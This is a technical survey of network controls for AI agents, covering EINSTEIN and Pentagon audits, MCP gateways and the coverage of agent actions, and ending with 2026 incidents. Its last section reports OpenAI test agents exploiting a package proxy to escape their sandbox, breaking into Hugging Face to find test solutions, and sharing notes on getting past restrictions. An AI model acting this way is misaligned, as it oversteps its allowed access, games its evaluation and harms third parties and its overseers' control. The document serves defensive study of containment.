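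The user therefore has to expect the proxy to break occasionally, and may be tempted to fix it with a broad rule that lets everything through, like those on more than 60% of the firewalls in Wool's study. A short test after every update to the agent, the gateway or the service would help to avoid this. On a test account, the assistant tries to create a draft, send it and delete a message, and only the first should succeed. If it can't create the draft, the proxy has become too strict, and if it can send or delete, the proxy has stopped enforcing its rules. Without the test, the user would discover the lack of enforcement only from a missing message or an unintended email.

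## Audits of large network security programmes

Two US government programmes put shared inspection equipment on the network path so that protection would not depend only on how well each office secured its own systems. Neither was designed for AI agents. Government auditors later examined both and recorded details missing from the academic measurements of interception, such as how much traffic bypassed the devices and whether the operators knew how to use them.

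### What EINSTEIN inspects

EINSTEIN is the everyday name of the National Cybersecurity Protection System, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built for civilian federal agencies. It grew in three stages:

1. EINSTEIN 1 (2003) records who communicates with whom. Each record contains the two numeric addresses, the ports, the time and the protocol, but not the content.
2. EINSTEIN 2 compares traffic with signatures, which are patterns known from earlier attacks, and alerts an analyst when one matches.
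3. EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated (2013) blocked traffic. Internet providers ran it for the agencies, partly with classified information about attackers.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the system in *Information Security* (2016). DHS had spent over $1.2 billion on it by the end of fiscal year 2014 and expected to spend about $5.7 billion in total through 2018. At the time of the review, the third stage could only block lookups of known malicious host names and filter incoming email. It did not check web content.

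### Traffic that bypassed the sensors

All 23 agencies that had to use EINSTEIN sent some traffic past its sensors, but only 5 received the blocking service. DHS reported that the sensors monitored about 88.5% of the agencies' internet traffic in fiscal year 2014. That figure is uncertain because agencies did not have to tell DHS when they changed their networks. DHS considered routing the agencies' responsibility and gave them no guidance on it. GAO pointed out that DHS therefore could not tell whether it was seeing all of an agency's traffic or only part of it.

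Four of the five agencies that GAO studied closely said some of their traffic did not pass through the sensors. Their reasons have fairly close equivalents for a company that wants its AI agents to use a gateway.

| Why agency traffic missed EINSTEIN | Possible equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|
| The sensors lacked capacity | The gateway is slow, so somebody exempts the busiest agents |
| Business partners had direct connections | A hosted agent calls the service from its supplier's servers |
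| Agencies had connections to each other that avoided the internet gateways | Agents pass data to one another inside the company |
| Some communications were encrypted | A program rejects the proxy's certificate, so somebody exempts it from decryption |
| Backup lines were seldom used | A fallback route takes over when the gateway fails |

In GAO's December 2018 review, *Federal Information Security*, officials at 13 of the 23 agencies said that some of their external traffic still did not pass through EINSTEIN. One agency put that share at 20%. By then a law required agencies to use the system for all such traffic.

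A gateway's log can't reveal these routes, because requests that use them never reach the gateway. If the service keeps an activity log, an administrator can compare the two. If an action appears only in the service's log, either the agent took another route or the user performed the action.

### Signatures for 29 of 489 vulnerabilities

GAO also tested how well EINSTEIN's signatures matched current threats. They provided some coverage for 29 (about 6%) of the 489 vulnerabilities published in 2014 for five common programs (Adobe Acrobat, Flash, Internet Explorer, Java and Microsoft Office). The share for individual programs ranged from 1.2% to 80%. Coverage was better for 12 advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded attackers who pursue a target over a long period), with reasonable coverage for 8 and partial coverage for 4.

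One cause was that the tool DHS used to manage its signatures could not link them to the public list of vulnerabilities, so nobody could easily see which vulnerabilities lacked a signature. The software also forced every sensor to use the same set of signatures. DHS had over 9,000 signatures but kept only about 2,300 switched on at a time.

DHS officials accepted the count but disputed its importance. They said EINSTEIN was meant mainly to protect against foreign governments, and agencies with their own detection systems could deal with common vulnerabilities. This division of labour is reasonable, but some agencies had no strong detection system of their own, and EINSTEIN did not fully cover advanced attackers either.

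The 6% does not measure the share of attacks that EINSTEIN would have caught, because attackers use some vulnerabilities far more than others. A few well-chosen signatures could therefore stop many attacks. DHS had published a list of the 30 vulnerabilities that attackers targeted most, but GAO did not report how many of them the signatures covered.

The figure also has no direct counterpart in the mail assistant's proxy. EINSTEIN passes everything it does not recognise as malicious, so an attack for which it has no signature can get through. The proxy uses an allowlist, which needs to list only a few permitted Gmail operations rather than every known attack.

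GAO could not determine in either review how much harm EINSTEIN prevented, because DHS had no measure of it. DHS counted 297 incidents detected in fiscal year 2014 and reported how quickly it had notified the agencies. When GAO checked 24 of those notifications, DHS could not produce evidence that it had sent 12 of them.

### Encryption

According to GAO, DHS had concluded by 2018 that EINSTEIN could not feasibly scan encrypted traffic, and DHS officials were still researching alternatives. CISA (2021), the DHS agency that now runs the system, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that encryption had become so common that EINSTEIN 2 "no longer provides the visibility that CISA needs".

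Decrypting traffic would have been harder for EINSTEIN than for a proxy that serves one agent. EINSTEIN's sensors were outside the networks of many agencies, so every agency would presumably have had to install a new certificate authority on its machines or hand over its keys. The mail assistant's user has to change only one sandbox. A company that wants to inspect the traffic of thousands of agents, run by different departments on different software, would face a problem closer to EINSTEIN's.

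### SolarWinds and the case for partial cover

In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had hidden a backdoor in Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. The backdoor potentially exposed nearly 18,000 organisations, and the attackers used it against a much smaller number of them, including federal agencies. EINSTEIN did not detect the intrusions because nobody had a signature for them yet. CISA was also using machine learning to analyse traffic at two internet providers, but this did not detect the attack either. According to CISA, commercial products that look for unusual behaviour also missed it.

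A much simpler control, a firewall that blocked all outgoing connections from the Orion servers, stopped the attack on some networks. The backdoor had to contact its controllers for instructions, and when Wyden asked whether such a firewall would have neutralised it, CISA agreed that it would. CISA had seen victims' networks where the firewall blocked the connection attempts and the attackers got no further. Administrators could set this rule without knowing about the attack, because these servers had little reason to contact the internet.

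This is some of the best evidence from the older programmes for restricting an agent's destinations, though it comes from an unstated number of networks and one type of attack. CISA cautioned that the measure does not work against every intrusion and may be impractical where a server needs outside access. It supported the official advice to block all traffic except what is needed, but thought it impractical to impose particular settings on agencies with such different needs. An AI agent that uses an outside service always needs some outside access, so a firewall can limit its routes but not close them all.

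EINSTEIN's defenders argue that it was useful even though it missed the initial SolarWinds attack. In Federal News Network's *How CISA limited the impact of the SolarWinds attack*, Matt Hartman of CISA said that private companies supplied the attack's addresses and host names, and that CISA then searched EINSTEIN 1's old records for them. CISA found suspicious traffic at a handful of agencies, which helped it identify further victims. Hartman said that without EINSTEIN, some departments might still not have known they were victims. In the 2015 breach at the Office of Personnel Management, intruders took the background investigation files of 21.5 million people. DHS loaded signatures from that attack into EINSTEIN, which Suzanne Spaulding, a former senior DHS official, said prevented the same attack from succeeding elsewhere.

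Hartman and Spaulding had both been responsible for the system, and neither said how many attacks it stopped. But their argument does not depend on EINSTEIN catching every attack. Once one agency had discovered an attack, the others were protected as soon as they received a signature for it, even if they had not yet repaired their own systems. The search of old records is also persuasive because it used only addresses, ports and times, which a proxy could log even if it couldn't decrypt an agent's traffic. If a tool server later turned out to be malicious, the administrator could find out from the log which agents had contacted it, but not what data they had sent.

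### What remains of EINSTEIN

DHS closed the blocking stage in December 2023, according to CISA's *Protective DNS FAQ* (2024). Its replacement, Protective DNS, is a name server that blocks lookups of known malicious host names. Unlike its predecessor, it covers laptops and phones away from the office, which closes one of the old routing gaps. Because it acts on the lookup, it does not need to decrypt web traffic. CISA's *Securing Federal Networks* reports that it has blocked more than 1.86 billion malicious connections since 2021. That number is a poor measure of how many attacks failed, since one infected computer may try the same address thousands of times.

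CISA's *EINSTEIN*, a description written after the blocking stage closed, lists the first two stages as still in operation. According to this description, EINSTEIN 2 produces about 30,000 alerts on a typical day, and CISA's staff evaluate all of them. That averages roughly 21 a minute. Federal News Network (2023) reported that CISA planned to move EINSTEIN's analysis and information sharing to a successor, the Cyber Analytics and Data System.

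The future of both EINSTEIN and its successor is uncertain. The administration's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 gives EINSTEIN's parent programme no money, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the proposal would cut the successor by 55%. The sensors may keep running anyway, because some functions have moved to other parts of the budget. EINSTEIN's legal authority was due to expire on 30 September 2026. That month, the House of Representatives approved a stopgap bill to extend it to 11 December, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

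### The Pentagon's regional stacks

The US Department of Defense tried to solve the routing problem by reducing the number of routes. It planned to replace more than 1,000 local sets of security equipment at its bases with 48 Joint Regional Security Stacks, 23 for its unclassified network and 25 for its secret one. A typical unclassified stack filled 20 racks with firewalls, routers and other devices for inspecting traffic and detecting intrusions.

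The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Implementation of the Joint Regional Security Stacks* (2019) found that the stacks were meeting the programme's aim of reducing the number of points where an attacker could enter the network. By March 2019, 13 stacks had replaced the separate access points of 144 installations, a reduction of 131. But the stacks did not achieve the programme's other aims of giving defenders timely information and making the network more secure overall.

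Much of the trouble came from how the department managed the project. It classified the stacks as a "technology refresh", a routine replacement of old equipment, although it expected to spend about $2.2 billion on them. The project was therefore not subject to the rules that require a major new system to have formal requirements, a test plan and a training plan. Officials did not list the required functions until almost two years after installation began, and they omitted some that operators needed, such as obtaining and reviewing log files to detect unauthorised activity.

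Between May 2017 and April 2018, only 3 of 37 Army operators and 10 of 186 Air Force operators at the sites the auditors visited received training on the equipment based on realistic scenarios. The responsible agency had also not fixed known vulnerabilities of the two most serious grades in the stacks. The public version of the audit withholds the details. Such weaknesses matter more after consolidation because each stack served an average of about 11 installations.

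The Pentagon's independent testing office had judged the stacks more harshly. After an operational assessment in March 2018, it called their performance in securing the department's networks "poor", partly because of severe staff shortages, Federal News Network reported. It recommended that the department stop installing stacks until they could help defenders detect and respond to realistic attacks. It also asked whether each stack was receiving more data than anyone could manage securely.

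The department's chief information officer responded in December 2018 that the move to the stacks would slow until known problems were resolved. After the Inspector General's audit, however, officials told Federal News Network that the findings rested on outdated information and that they had no plans to pause. In 2021 the Pentagon decided to phase out the stacks in favour of a project called Thunderdome.

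The audit shows that a device can receive the right traffic and still provide little protection. Better training and planning might have produced a different result, so the audit doesn't prove that central inspection is bound to fail. A gateway that blocks agents' calls by fixed rules needs less from its operators than a system whose alerts they must interpret, but somebody still has to write its rules and install its updates.

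### Moving the check to the application

Thunderdome uses zero trust, an approach in which a computer gains no permissions by being inside the network and each request needs its own check. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies, adopted the same approach for the civilian government in memorandum M-22-09 of January 2022. Agencies had to meet its goals by the end of September 2024.

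Under the memorandum, agencies may still inspect traffic, but they should weigh the depth of their monitoring against the risk that an inspection device is vulnerable or compromised. Agencies that don't decrypt traffic can still analyse its visible features, such as addresses and volumes. The memorandum also calls for people to prove their identity to each application instead of once to the network, and for agencies to secure applications as if they were open to the internet.

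This is close to the end-to-end argument, since it places the decision about a request in the application, where the request's effects are known. An agency can follow this advice for software it owns or buys under contract, but a Gmail user can't because the application belongs to Google. M-22-09 is therefore good evidence that a large organisation that can put controls in its applications should not rely on the network alone, but it offers little help to somebody who can't.

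### Devices that declare their destinations

Owners of cameras, thermostats and light bulbs have a similar problem, because they usually can't alter the software inside. Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD), an internet standard published as RFC 8520 in 2019, lets the network confine such a device to the connections it needs:

1. The device gives the network a web address that its manufacturer chose.
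2. A program on the network, called the MUD manager, downloads a file from that address and checks the manufacturer's signature.
3. The file lists the hosts and protocols that the device uses.
4. The MUD manager turns the list into rules for the network's switches or firewall, which refuse all other connections.

A thermostat with a security flaw could then still contact its manufacturer but not attack a laptop on the same network. The owner doesn't have to work out the rules, which removes much of the labour that led to errors in the firewalls Wool studied.

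The manufacturer has to do that work instead, and few have done so. Hamza and colleagues generated the profiles they studied in *Clear as MUD* (2018) from the recorded traffic of 28 consumer devices. Profiles made this way may omit things a device rarely does, such as an emergency update. Like ceLLMate's sitemaps, the standard depends on effort by a company that gains little from it.

MUD suits devices with a narrow purpose, and RFC 8520 does not aim to cover general-purpose computers. The mail assistant would qualify because it needs to reach only Gmail and the company that runs its model, but a coding agent that may need any of thousands of websites would not. Even for the mail assistant, a MUD file could restrict only the destination of its traffic, so it could not distinguish drafting an email from sending one.

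### Virtual patching and the Cloudflare outage

A web application firewall reads each decrypted request to a website before the website receives it. When somebody discovers a flaw in the website's software, the firewall's operator can add a rule to block requests designed to exploit it. This is called virtual patching. It protects a website whose owner has not yet installed a fix for the flaw, or can't because the software's maker no longer supports the software.

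Speed is the main attraction, because one firewall company can protect many websites at once. It is also a source of risk, as an outage at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025 demonstrated. That week, the makers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, had disclosed a serious flaw in its server software. Cloudflare's published account describes how the attempt to protect customers went wrong:

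1. Cloudflare's firewall held only the first 128 kilobytes of a request's body in memory for inspection. Engineers began raising this to 1 megabyte, because many of the affected websites accepted requests of that size.
2. They introduced the larger limit gradually, and noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support it.
3. They switched the testing tool off through a separate system that sends a change to the whole network within seconds.
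4. On an older version of Cloudflare's proxy, this triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. The proxy answered requests with an error message instead of forwarding them.

The failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for roughly 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. No attacker was involved. The engineers had taken more care with the change that looked risky than with the one that looked harmless.

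A firewall with a 128-kilobyte inspection limit can receive and decrypt a long request but leave most of it uninspected. A gateway for agents also has to decide how to handle long messages, and if it enforces permissions, it should refuse any message it can't inspect in full.

Cloudflare said afterwards that it would make its systems keep running in more cases when a configuration is faulty, if necessary by passing traffic without some of the usual checks. This is often sensible for a public website, because the site has its own defences and an outage blocks every visitor. It would be the wrong choice for the mail assistant's proxy, which has no further check behind it.

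Another advantage of virtual patching over the proxy is that its rules are normally temporary. A rule has to hold only until the website's owner installs the repair, and missing a few attacks in the meantime may be acceptable. The proxy's rules may have to remain correct for as long as the mail assistant is in use, because its user is waiting for a permission that Google may never offer.

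## Which agent actions today's gateways can see

DHS could not tell how much of an agency's traffic EINSTEIN missed, and a company may not know how much of its AI agents' activity its gateway misses. Some agent actions never produce a request at the gateway, and others produce one it can't interpret. The table lists six of these gaps and what can close each one.

| Agent action | What a control on the customer's network sees | What can cover the rest |
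|---|---|---|
| A tool runs as a process on the agent's machine | Only the tool's own web requests, at an egress proxy | A sandbox on that machine |
| A tool runs on the model provider's servers | The request to the model, but not what the tool does | The provider's settings and the service's permissions |
| The agent runs inside a cloud service | Nothing, unless the customer routes the agent's traffic through its own network | The cloud's outbound rules, or a virtual network with a firewall |
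| A browser agent uses a person's session | The requests, but not whether the person or the agent made them | A separate browser profile or machine for the agent |
| Agents in one cloud contact each other | Nothing at the company's internet connection | Internal network rules and a sidecar for each agent |
| The agent uses an allowed domain that serves many customers | The host name, or the whole request if a proxy decrypts it | Rules about accounts and operations |

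### Tools on the agent's own machine

An agent calls an MCP server on its own machine through a method called stdio. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the agent's software starts the server as a child process, a program launched by another program. Remote servers use Streamable HTTP, MCP's web-based transport.

A gateway elsewhere on the network doesn't receive the calls an agent makes to local tools over stdio, and an egress proxy can check only the web requests those tools make. If a local tool deletes a folder of saved attachments, no network device can detect it. To control such deletions, the administrator needs a sandbox that limits which files and programs the tool can use. A gateway program on the same machine could also start the local servers itself and check each call before passing it on.

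Users can easily add local tools. Pirch and colleagues explain that add-ons called skills can include third-party programs, and that marketplaces offered over a million skills by spring 2026. In February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills.

Pogorelec (2026) describes Wirken, an open-source gateway that connects messaging apps such as Signal and Slack to AI agents. It isolates some local actions but not others. It runs shell commands in a temporary container without network access, and does not run them if the container is unavailable. However, MCP servers that run as child processes make their own outgoing connections, as does the software that contacts the model.

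Pogorelec lists other limits. Wirken's detector flags suspected prompt injections but lets them through. In a shared channel, when one person approves some kinds of action, the approval covers everyone who writes there until it expires. The agents share the gateway's memory space, so an attacker who ran code inside an agent might be able to interfere with the gateway.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) published a design that closes this gap by making a proxy the agent's only route out. According to CNCF, the design controls where an agent communicates but not whether its decisions are right, and somebody has to secure and monitor the proxy.

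### How many tool servers run locally

The best figures on local and remote tools come from the official MCP registry, a public list of servers. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted every entry on two dates. On 14 July 2026, 50.4% of the servers could only be installed locally and 42.6% were available only at a remote address. By 22 August, 43.6% were local only and 49.7% were remote only. About 5% offered both on each date. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, later counted the entries with a usable remote address.

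| Date in 2026 | Servers in the registry | Share with a remote address |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | 16,548 | 48% |
| 22 August | 24,135 | 55% |
| 24 October | 49,562 | 63% |

The October count includes only active entries with certain kinds of address. This stricter rule would tend to lower the share, so it can't explain the increase. But the registry is changing quickly, and a few publishers with many listings could shift the balance within weeks. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), whose publisher updates its figures monthly, gives 64,935 servers on 15 November.

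These counts cover what developers offer, whether or not agents use it, so a server with a million users counts the same as one that nobody has installed. Many listed servers also don't work. Afsar tried to start 400 randomly chosen local servers, once each and without credentials. Of these, 195 completed the opening exchange with the test program, 150 failed to start properly, and 53 needed credentials.

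In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring use. They collected 9,200 entries from public projects' configuration files, each naming a server for an agent to use. They leave the split between local and remote servers to other researchers, and warn that an entry does not show that anyone runs the server. In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) examined the agents' side in August 2025. By their detailed count, 339 of 341 client programs could use local servers over stdio, but only 95 supported Streamable HTTP. (The paper's introduction gives different figures.) Support for remote servers has probably grown since then, but a company can't assume that its agents have stopped using local ones.

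If usage shifts towards remote servers, as the registry has, gateways will receive more of the tool calls, but egress proxies will see less of what the tools do. Suppose a mail assistant asks a remote server to create a Gmail draft, and the server also copies the mailbox to another site. The gateway sees an ordinary request for a draft. The copied mail goes from the server to the other site, so only the server's operator or Gmail could detect the copying. A local server would have to send the copied mail through the user's own proxy.

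For now, a gateway needs to read message bodies to identify some tool calls. The July 2026 revision of MCP put the tool's name in a header, but many servers still use older versions. Wang and colleagues contacted 1,000 remote servers in November without logging in. Of the 549 that revealed which versions they supported, 400 (73%) showed support only for older ones. A gateway that reads only the new headers would have to refuse calls to those servers or forward them unchecked.

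A gateway also cannot rely on the server to describe what its tools do. MCP lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but Afsar found neither mark on 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in the sample. Where marks do exist, they are claims by the server's author. The administrator therefore has to decide which tools to permit, because a gateway that permits every tool not marked as destructive would let through harmful tools that were left unmarked.

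### Tools and agents in someone else's cloud

A company can't insert a proxy between Gmail and a hosted assistant such as Claude.ai, but it can turn off the connection in the provider's settings or revoke the assistant's access token at Google. If the company runs its own agent and buys only access to the model, a proxy can read the agent's requests to the model provider and block those that turn on the provider's tools, as SplitBench's relay does.

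Agents built inside a cloud service present a similar problem, but the cloud's operator can offer controls there. Microsoft Foundry, for example, is a service for building and running agents. According to Microsoft, its platform network contains the systems that host customers' agents and a separate service that runs tools. Traffic from both goes through a data proxy to the customer's databases and other resources, without passing through a firewall in the customer's office.

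Microsoft lets customers connect their agents to a virtual network, a private network inside the cloud, where they can install their own firewall and set the routes. Alternatively, Microsoft can manage the network and restrict which resources the agents reach. According to Microsoft's *Agent Service and network access*, a customer who wants hosted agents in a virtual network must set this up when creating the Foundry account. The store that holds the agents' software images must also remain reachable from the public internet.

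In September 2026, Microsoft added a control that needs no firewall. Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, gives the example of an agent that checks invoices and needs only a finance service and a vendor service:

1. The administrator writes a policy that allows those two host names and denies everything else.
2. In audit mode, Foundry records the agent's connections without enforcing the policy, so the administrator can find destinations missing from the list.
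3. In enforced mode, Foundry refuses connections to destinations that the policy does not allow.
4. The administrator tests one permitted call and one that the policy should refuse.

The policy applies to the agent's whole process, so it covers requests that a check inside one function would miss, such as those made by another function or a newly added library. But Imam's rules match host names, so they can't prevent the agent from approving a payment at the finance service when it should only look one up. Foundry also allows the connections its own platform needs, regardless of the policy. Microsoft offers the control as a preview for development and evaluation, not for production use, and without a service guarantee.

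Foundry has separate guardrails that examine a proposed tool call or a tool's response for harmful content. According to Microsoft, these checks are also in preview, and the only agents they cover are those developed in Foundry's own agent service. Because they check for harmful content rather than permission, they may allow a polite email that the assistant had no permission to send.

### Browser agents and a person's session

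When a browser agent shares a person's session, the agent's click on "delete" and the person's click produce the same request with the same session cookie, so an intercepting proxy has to block deletion for both or allow it for both.

The user can resolve this by giving the agent its own browser profile, container or machine, with a separate login and its own proxy. All traffic through this proxy then comes from the agent. With an extension such as ceLLMate installed only in the agent's profile, the proxy would not need to decrypt the traffic. Both the proxy and the extension still need an up-to-date sitemap of the website's requests. If the agent's browser runs on the provider's servers, the user can't install either and has to rely on the provider's controls.

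### Traffic between agents in one cloud

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, which may never communicate over the public internet. Microsoft presents this as an advantage of private networking in Foundry, where agents can reach MCP servers and data sources over private routes. Private routes reduce exposure to outsiders, but a proxy at the company's internet connection receives none of the traffic.

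Aviatrix, which sells a firewall for cloud networks, claims that neither Azure's own firewall nor Foundry's guardrails control connections between programs inside the virtual network. This seems too broad, because Microsoft's description of customer-owned networks includes security groups and routes, which can restrict internal connections. However, the administrator has to configure them, and rules written only for internet traffic will not restrict internal connections.

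Even correct internal rules may not stop an agent from getting around its limits through another agent. Suppose a research agent may not send mail but may contact a mail agent that can. If the research agent asks the mail agent to send a message, both connections are permitted, and the mail agent's gateway sees a request from an agent with the right to send. The gateway can block the message only if the request carries the identity and limits of the agent that started it. The Mandato proxy takes this approach by letting an agent pass on authority but not loosen its limits.

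### Allowed domains with many customers

A rule that allows traffic to a large service's domain also allows traffic to an attacker's account on that service. Houlamy and colleagues compared frameworks for testing coding agents and concluded that none, including their own, fully prevents an agent from misusing a service it is allowed to contact.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes how users of GitHub's MCP server could give its tools broad access to both private and public code repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could then read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. A host-name filter would see only connections to GitHub in both steps. A gateway that reads the arguments could limit the agent to one repository per task, or refuse all writes to public repositories. Tenant headers and credential injection,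 described earlier, would not help here, because they limit which account the agent can use and both repositories may belong to the same user.

Tool servers share infrastructure as well. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to contact 179 remote servers and reached 76. Cloudflare's network hosted 65 of them, so a firewall that filters by IP address could hardly tell them apart. Fifty-six were under a single hosting company's domain, and a rule that allowed the whole domain would allow every server under it.

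Sohail drew 150 of the 179 addresses from that hosting company's own directory, which exaggerates the company's share. The other 29 came from the official registry. Of the 20 that Sohail reached, none used the company's domain, but at least nine were on Cloudflare's network. The paper dates its measurements to June 2025, before most of the current servers existed.

Of the 76 servers, 63 required a login before listing their tools. This protects the servers, but a company can't scan a server's tools for hidden instructions until it has an account there. A gateway can still check the list when a user connects, and hold back new or changed tools until someone reviews them.

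### The NSA's advice on proxies

For connections to outside parties, the NSA's May 2026 guidance recommends a filtering outgoing proxy or a data loss prevention system, which searches outgoing traffic for confidential material. The rules should name specific web addresses and access methods. Such rules are more precise than Foundry's host-name rules and would suit the mail assistant's proxy, but they require decrypting the traffic.

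The NSA is more cautious about proxies designed for MCP, which it calls limited and "still maturing", and it advises particular care when they handle sensitive data. The two recommendations are consistent because an ordinary web proxy relies on older, better-tested software and also covers tools that don't use MCP. An administrator who wants rules about individual remote tools still needs an MCP gateway, but can put the ordinary proxy behind it as a second limit on destinations.

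For private data, the NSA prefers an MCP server on the organisation's own systems to reduce the risk of leaks. If that server uses stdio, the agent's calls to it bypass any separate gateway, so the guidance also recommends operating-system controls that isolate each tool and deny it files and internal networks it does not need. Together, a local server, a sandbox and a filtering proxy would restrict a tool's file access and filter its outgoing requests. The NSA bases this advice on known attacks and established security practice rather than on tests of the combination.

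### What companies know about their own agents

An administrator can close only the gaps that somebody has found. The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of all MCP agents and tools, logging their calls in detail, and regularly scanning the network for unauthorised servers. Scans don't find every server, however. *Exposed by Design* (2026) excludes stdio servers from its scans because they are local processes that don't accept connections from the internet. The study also found that 193 of 464 internet-facing servers were unreachable about three days later. Servers inside a company may be more stable, but an annual inventory would probably still miss many.

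Three companies have published figures on how many MCP servers go undetected. All three sell products related to the problem and appear to have paid for the work themselves.

- Clutch Security sells software for managing the credentials that programs use. As nhi-mgmt-group reports in *MCP Servers Under the Microscope*, the company estimates that about 15% of employees in an average organisation of 10,000 people run MCP servers. At two servers each, that makes 3,056, of which it classes 38% as unofficial.
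- dope.security's *MCP Servers Are the New Shadow IT* examined 10,000 devices and identified 56 common domains that employees' AI tools contacted. The company sells web-filtering software. A list of domains can't include local servers, which have no domain.
- DreamFactory's *35 MCP Server Statistics Every Enterprise Should Know in 2026* puts the share of MCP servers on machines without MCP-specific detection at 95%. DreamFactory sells a platform for controlling access to data.

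None of the three figures measures the share of agents that organisations monitor, or the share of forbidden actions that reach a control. The 95% is not the share of agents that go unmonitored, because a machine without MCP-specific detection may still have a sandbox or send its traffic through a proxy, and a machine with such detection may run an agent whose actions nobody reviews.

### Coverage compared with detection

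A gateway's overall effect depends on two rates. Coverage is the share of forbidden actions that reach the gateway in a form it can read. Detection is the share of those that it recognises and blocks. With one gateway:

share blocked = coverage × detection

Suppose that 45% of an organisation's forbidden actions pass through the gateway, and the gateway blocks 95% of those. It then blocks 0.45 × 0.95, or about 43%, of all forbidden actions. A product test that sent every forbidden action through the gateway would show a 95% block rate. The table compares three possible improvements, using only invented figures.

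| Arrangement | Calculation | Forbidden actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The original gateway | 0.45 × 0.95 | 43% |
| A perfect detector in the gateway | 0.45 × 1.00 | 45% |
| Coverage widened to 60% | 0.60 × 0.95 | 57% |
| A sandbox added for another 25% of actions, blocking 80% of those | 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.80 | 63% |

Perfecting the detector adds only about two percentage points, because the gateway can't block an action it never receives. The sandbox adds 20 points, even though it is a worse detector than the original gateway, because it covers actions that no control covered before.

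In this example, each additional point of coverage blocks another 0.95 of every hundred forbidden actions on average, and each additional point of detection blocks another 0.45. An additional point of coverage blocks more than an additional point of detection whenever coverage is the lower of the two rates. A gateway with 90% coverage and 50% detection would gain more from a better detector. Implementation time also matters, since a new rule in an existing gateway may take an hour while a sandbox for every employee's machine may take months.

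The formula assumes that a blocked agent gives up, but Ray's work on refusals gives reason to doubt this. If a third of the blocked actions later succeeded by an uncovered route, the original gateway would prevent only 28.5% of forbidden actions. Wider coverage would block more first attempts and leave fewer alternative routes.

The formula also counts every action equally, so an organisation can have high coverage because its gateway covers thousands of harmless mistakes, even if it misses the one tool that can delete the customer database. The organisation would do better to list the actions that could cause serious damage and check which control covers each.

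If the mail assistant runs in a closed container with no shell, browser or local tools, and the only Gmail token is in the proxy, nearly every request the assistant can make to Gmail passes through the proxy. The user should then spend any further effort on checking the proxy's rules. Requests from a hosted assistant that the same user connects to Gmail do not pass through the proxy.

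## Incidents of 2026 in which network controls failed

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing reached other people's systems, although the companies believed that network controls would prevent this. The published accounts cover only failures that somebody noticed, so they can show why a control failed but not how often it worked.

### A flaw in OpenAI's package proxy

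OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were permitted to access the network only through a package proxy, an internal server that fetches software from public collections and stores copies for the agents to install. The proxy was JFrog's Artifactory. In July, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the proxy to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

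A package proxy has to accept requests from the agents and send requests to the internet, so an agent that takes control of it can reach the internet too. A reference monitor must be small enough to test completely, but Artifactory is not, because it manages accounts, add-ons and several package formats. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand but missed the flaws.

The agents could make the proxy contact any site, so apparently no separate firewall limited its destinations. A firewall like the one for the mail assistant's proxy, but allowing only package sites, would have blocked the agents from most of the internet, though they could still have reached the package sites.

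The proxy also undermined the separation between agents. Many test runs shared a login to it, and agents left notes there for one another, including ways around the restrictions. Once one agent had found a flaw, others could use it. Giving each agent its own proxy would make this kind of sharing harder.

OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face, which took place between 11 and 13 July.

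| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using the shared notes, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
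| 5 July | After the proxy failed under heavy use, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' logins and blocked the known flaw |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual use of the proxy's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. Repairing one fault in a complex device is therefore weak evidence that the device is safe. According to Fortune (2026), JFrog has since fixed the flaw the agents used.

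Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. This fits the end-to-end argument, because Hugging Face could see the effects on its own servers and OpenAI could not.

OpenAI's changes to its network assume that an agent may take over any single device:

- Research machines may connect only to approved destinations. High-risk work gets no internet access, either directly or through another service, except to a cached internet service that some tasks need.
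- Untrusted code from a model runs in a virtual machine, with one set of network limits around the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster of machines.
- Additional controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach.

The second set of limits deals most directly with the July failure, since a flaw in one device should no longer be enough to open a route to the internet. OpenAI describes these measures but gives no test results. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) don't provide any either in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, because they spent their six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

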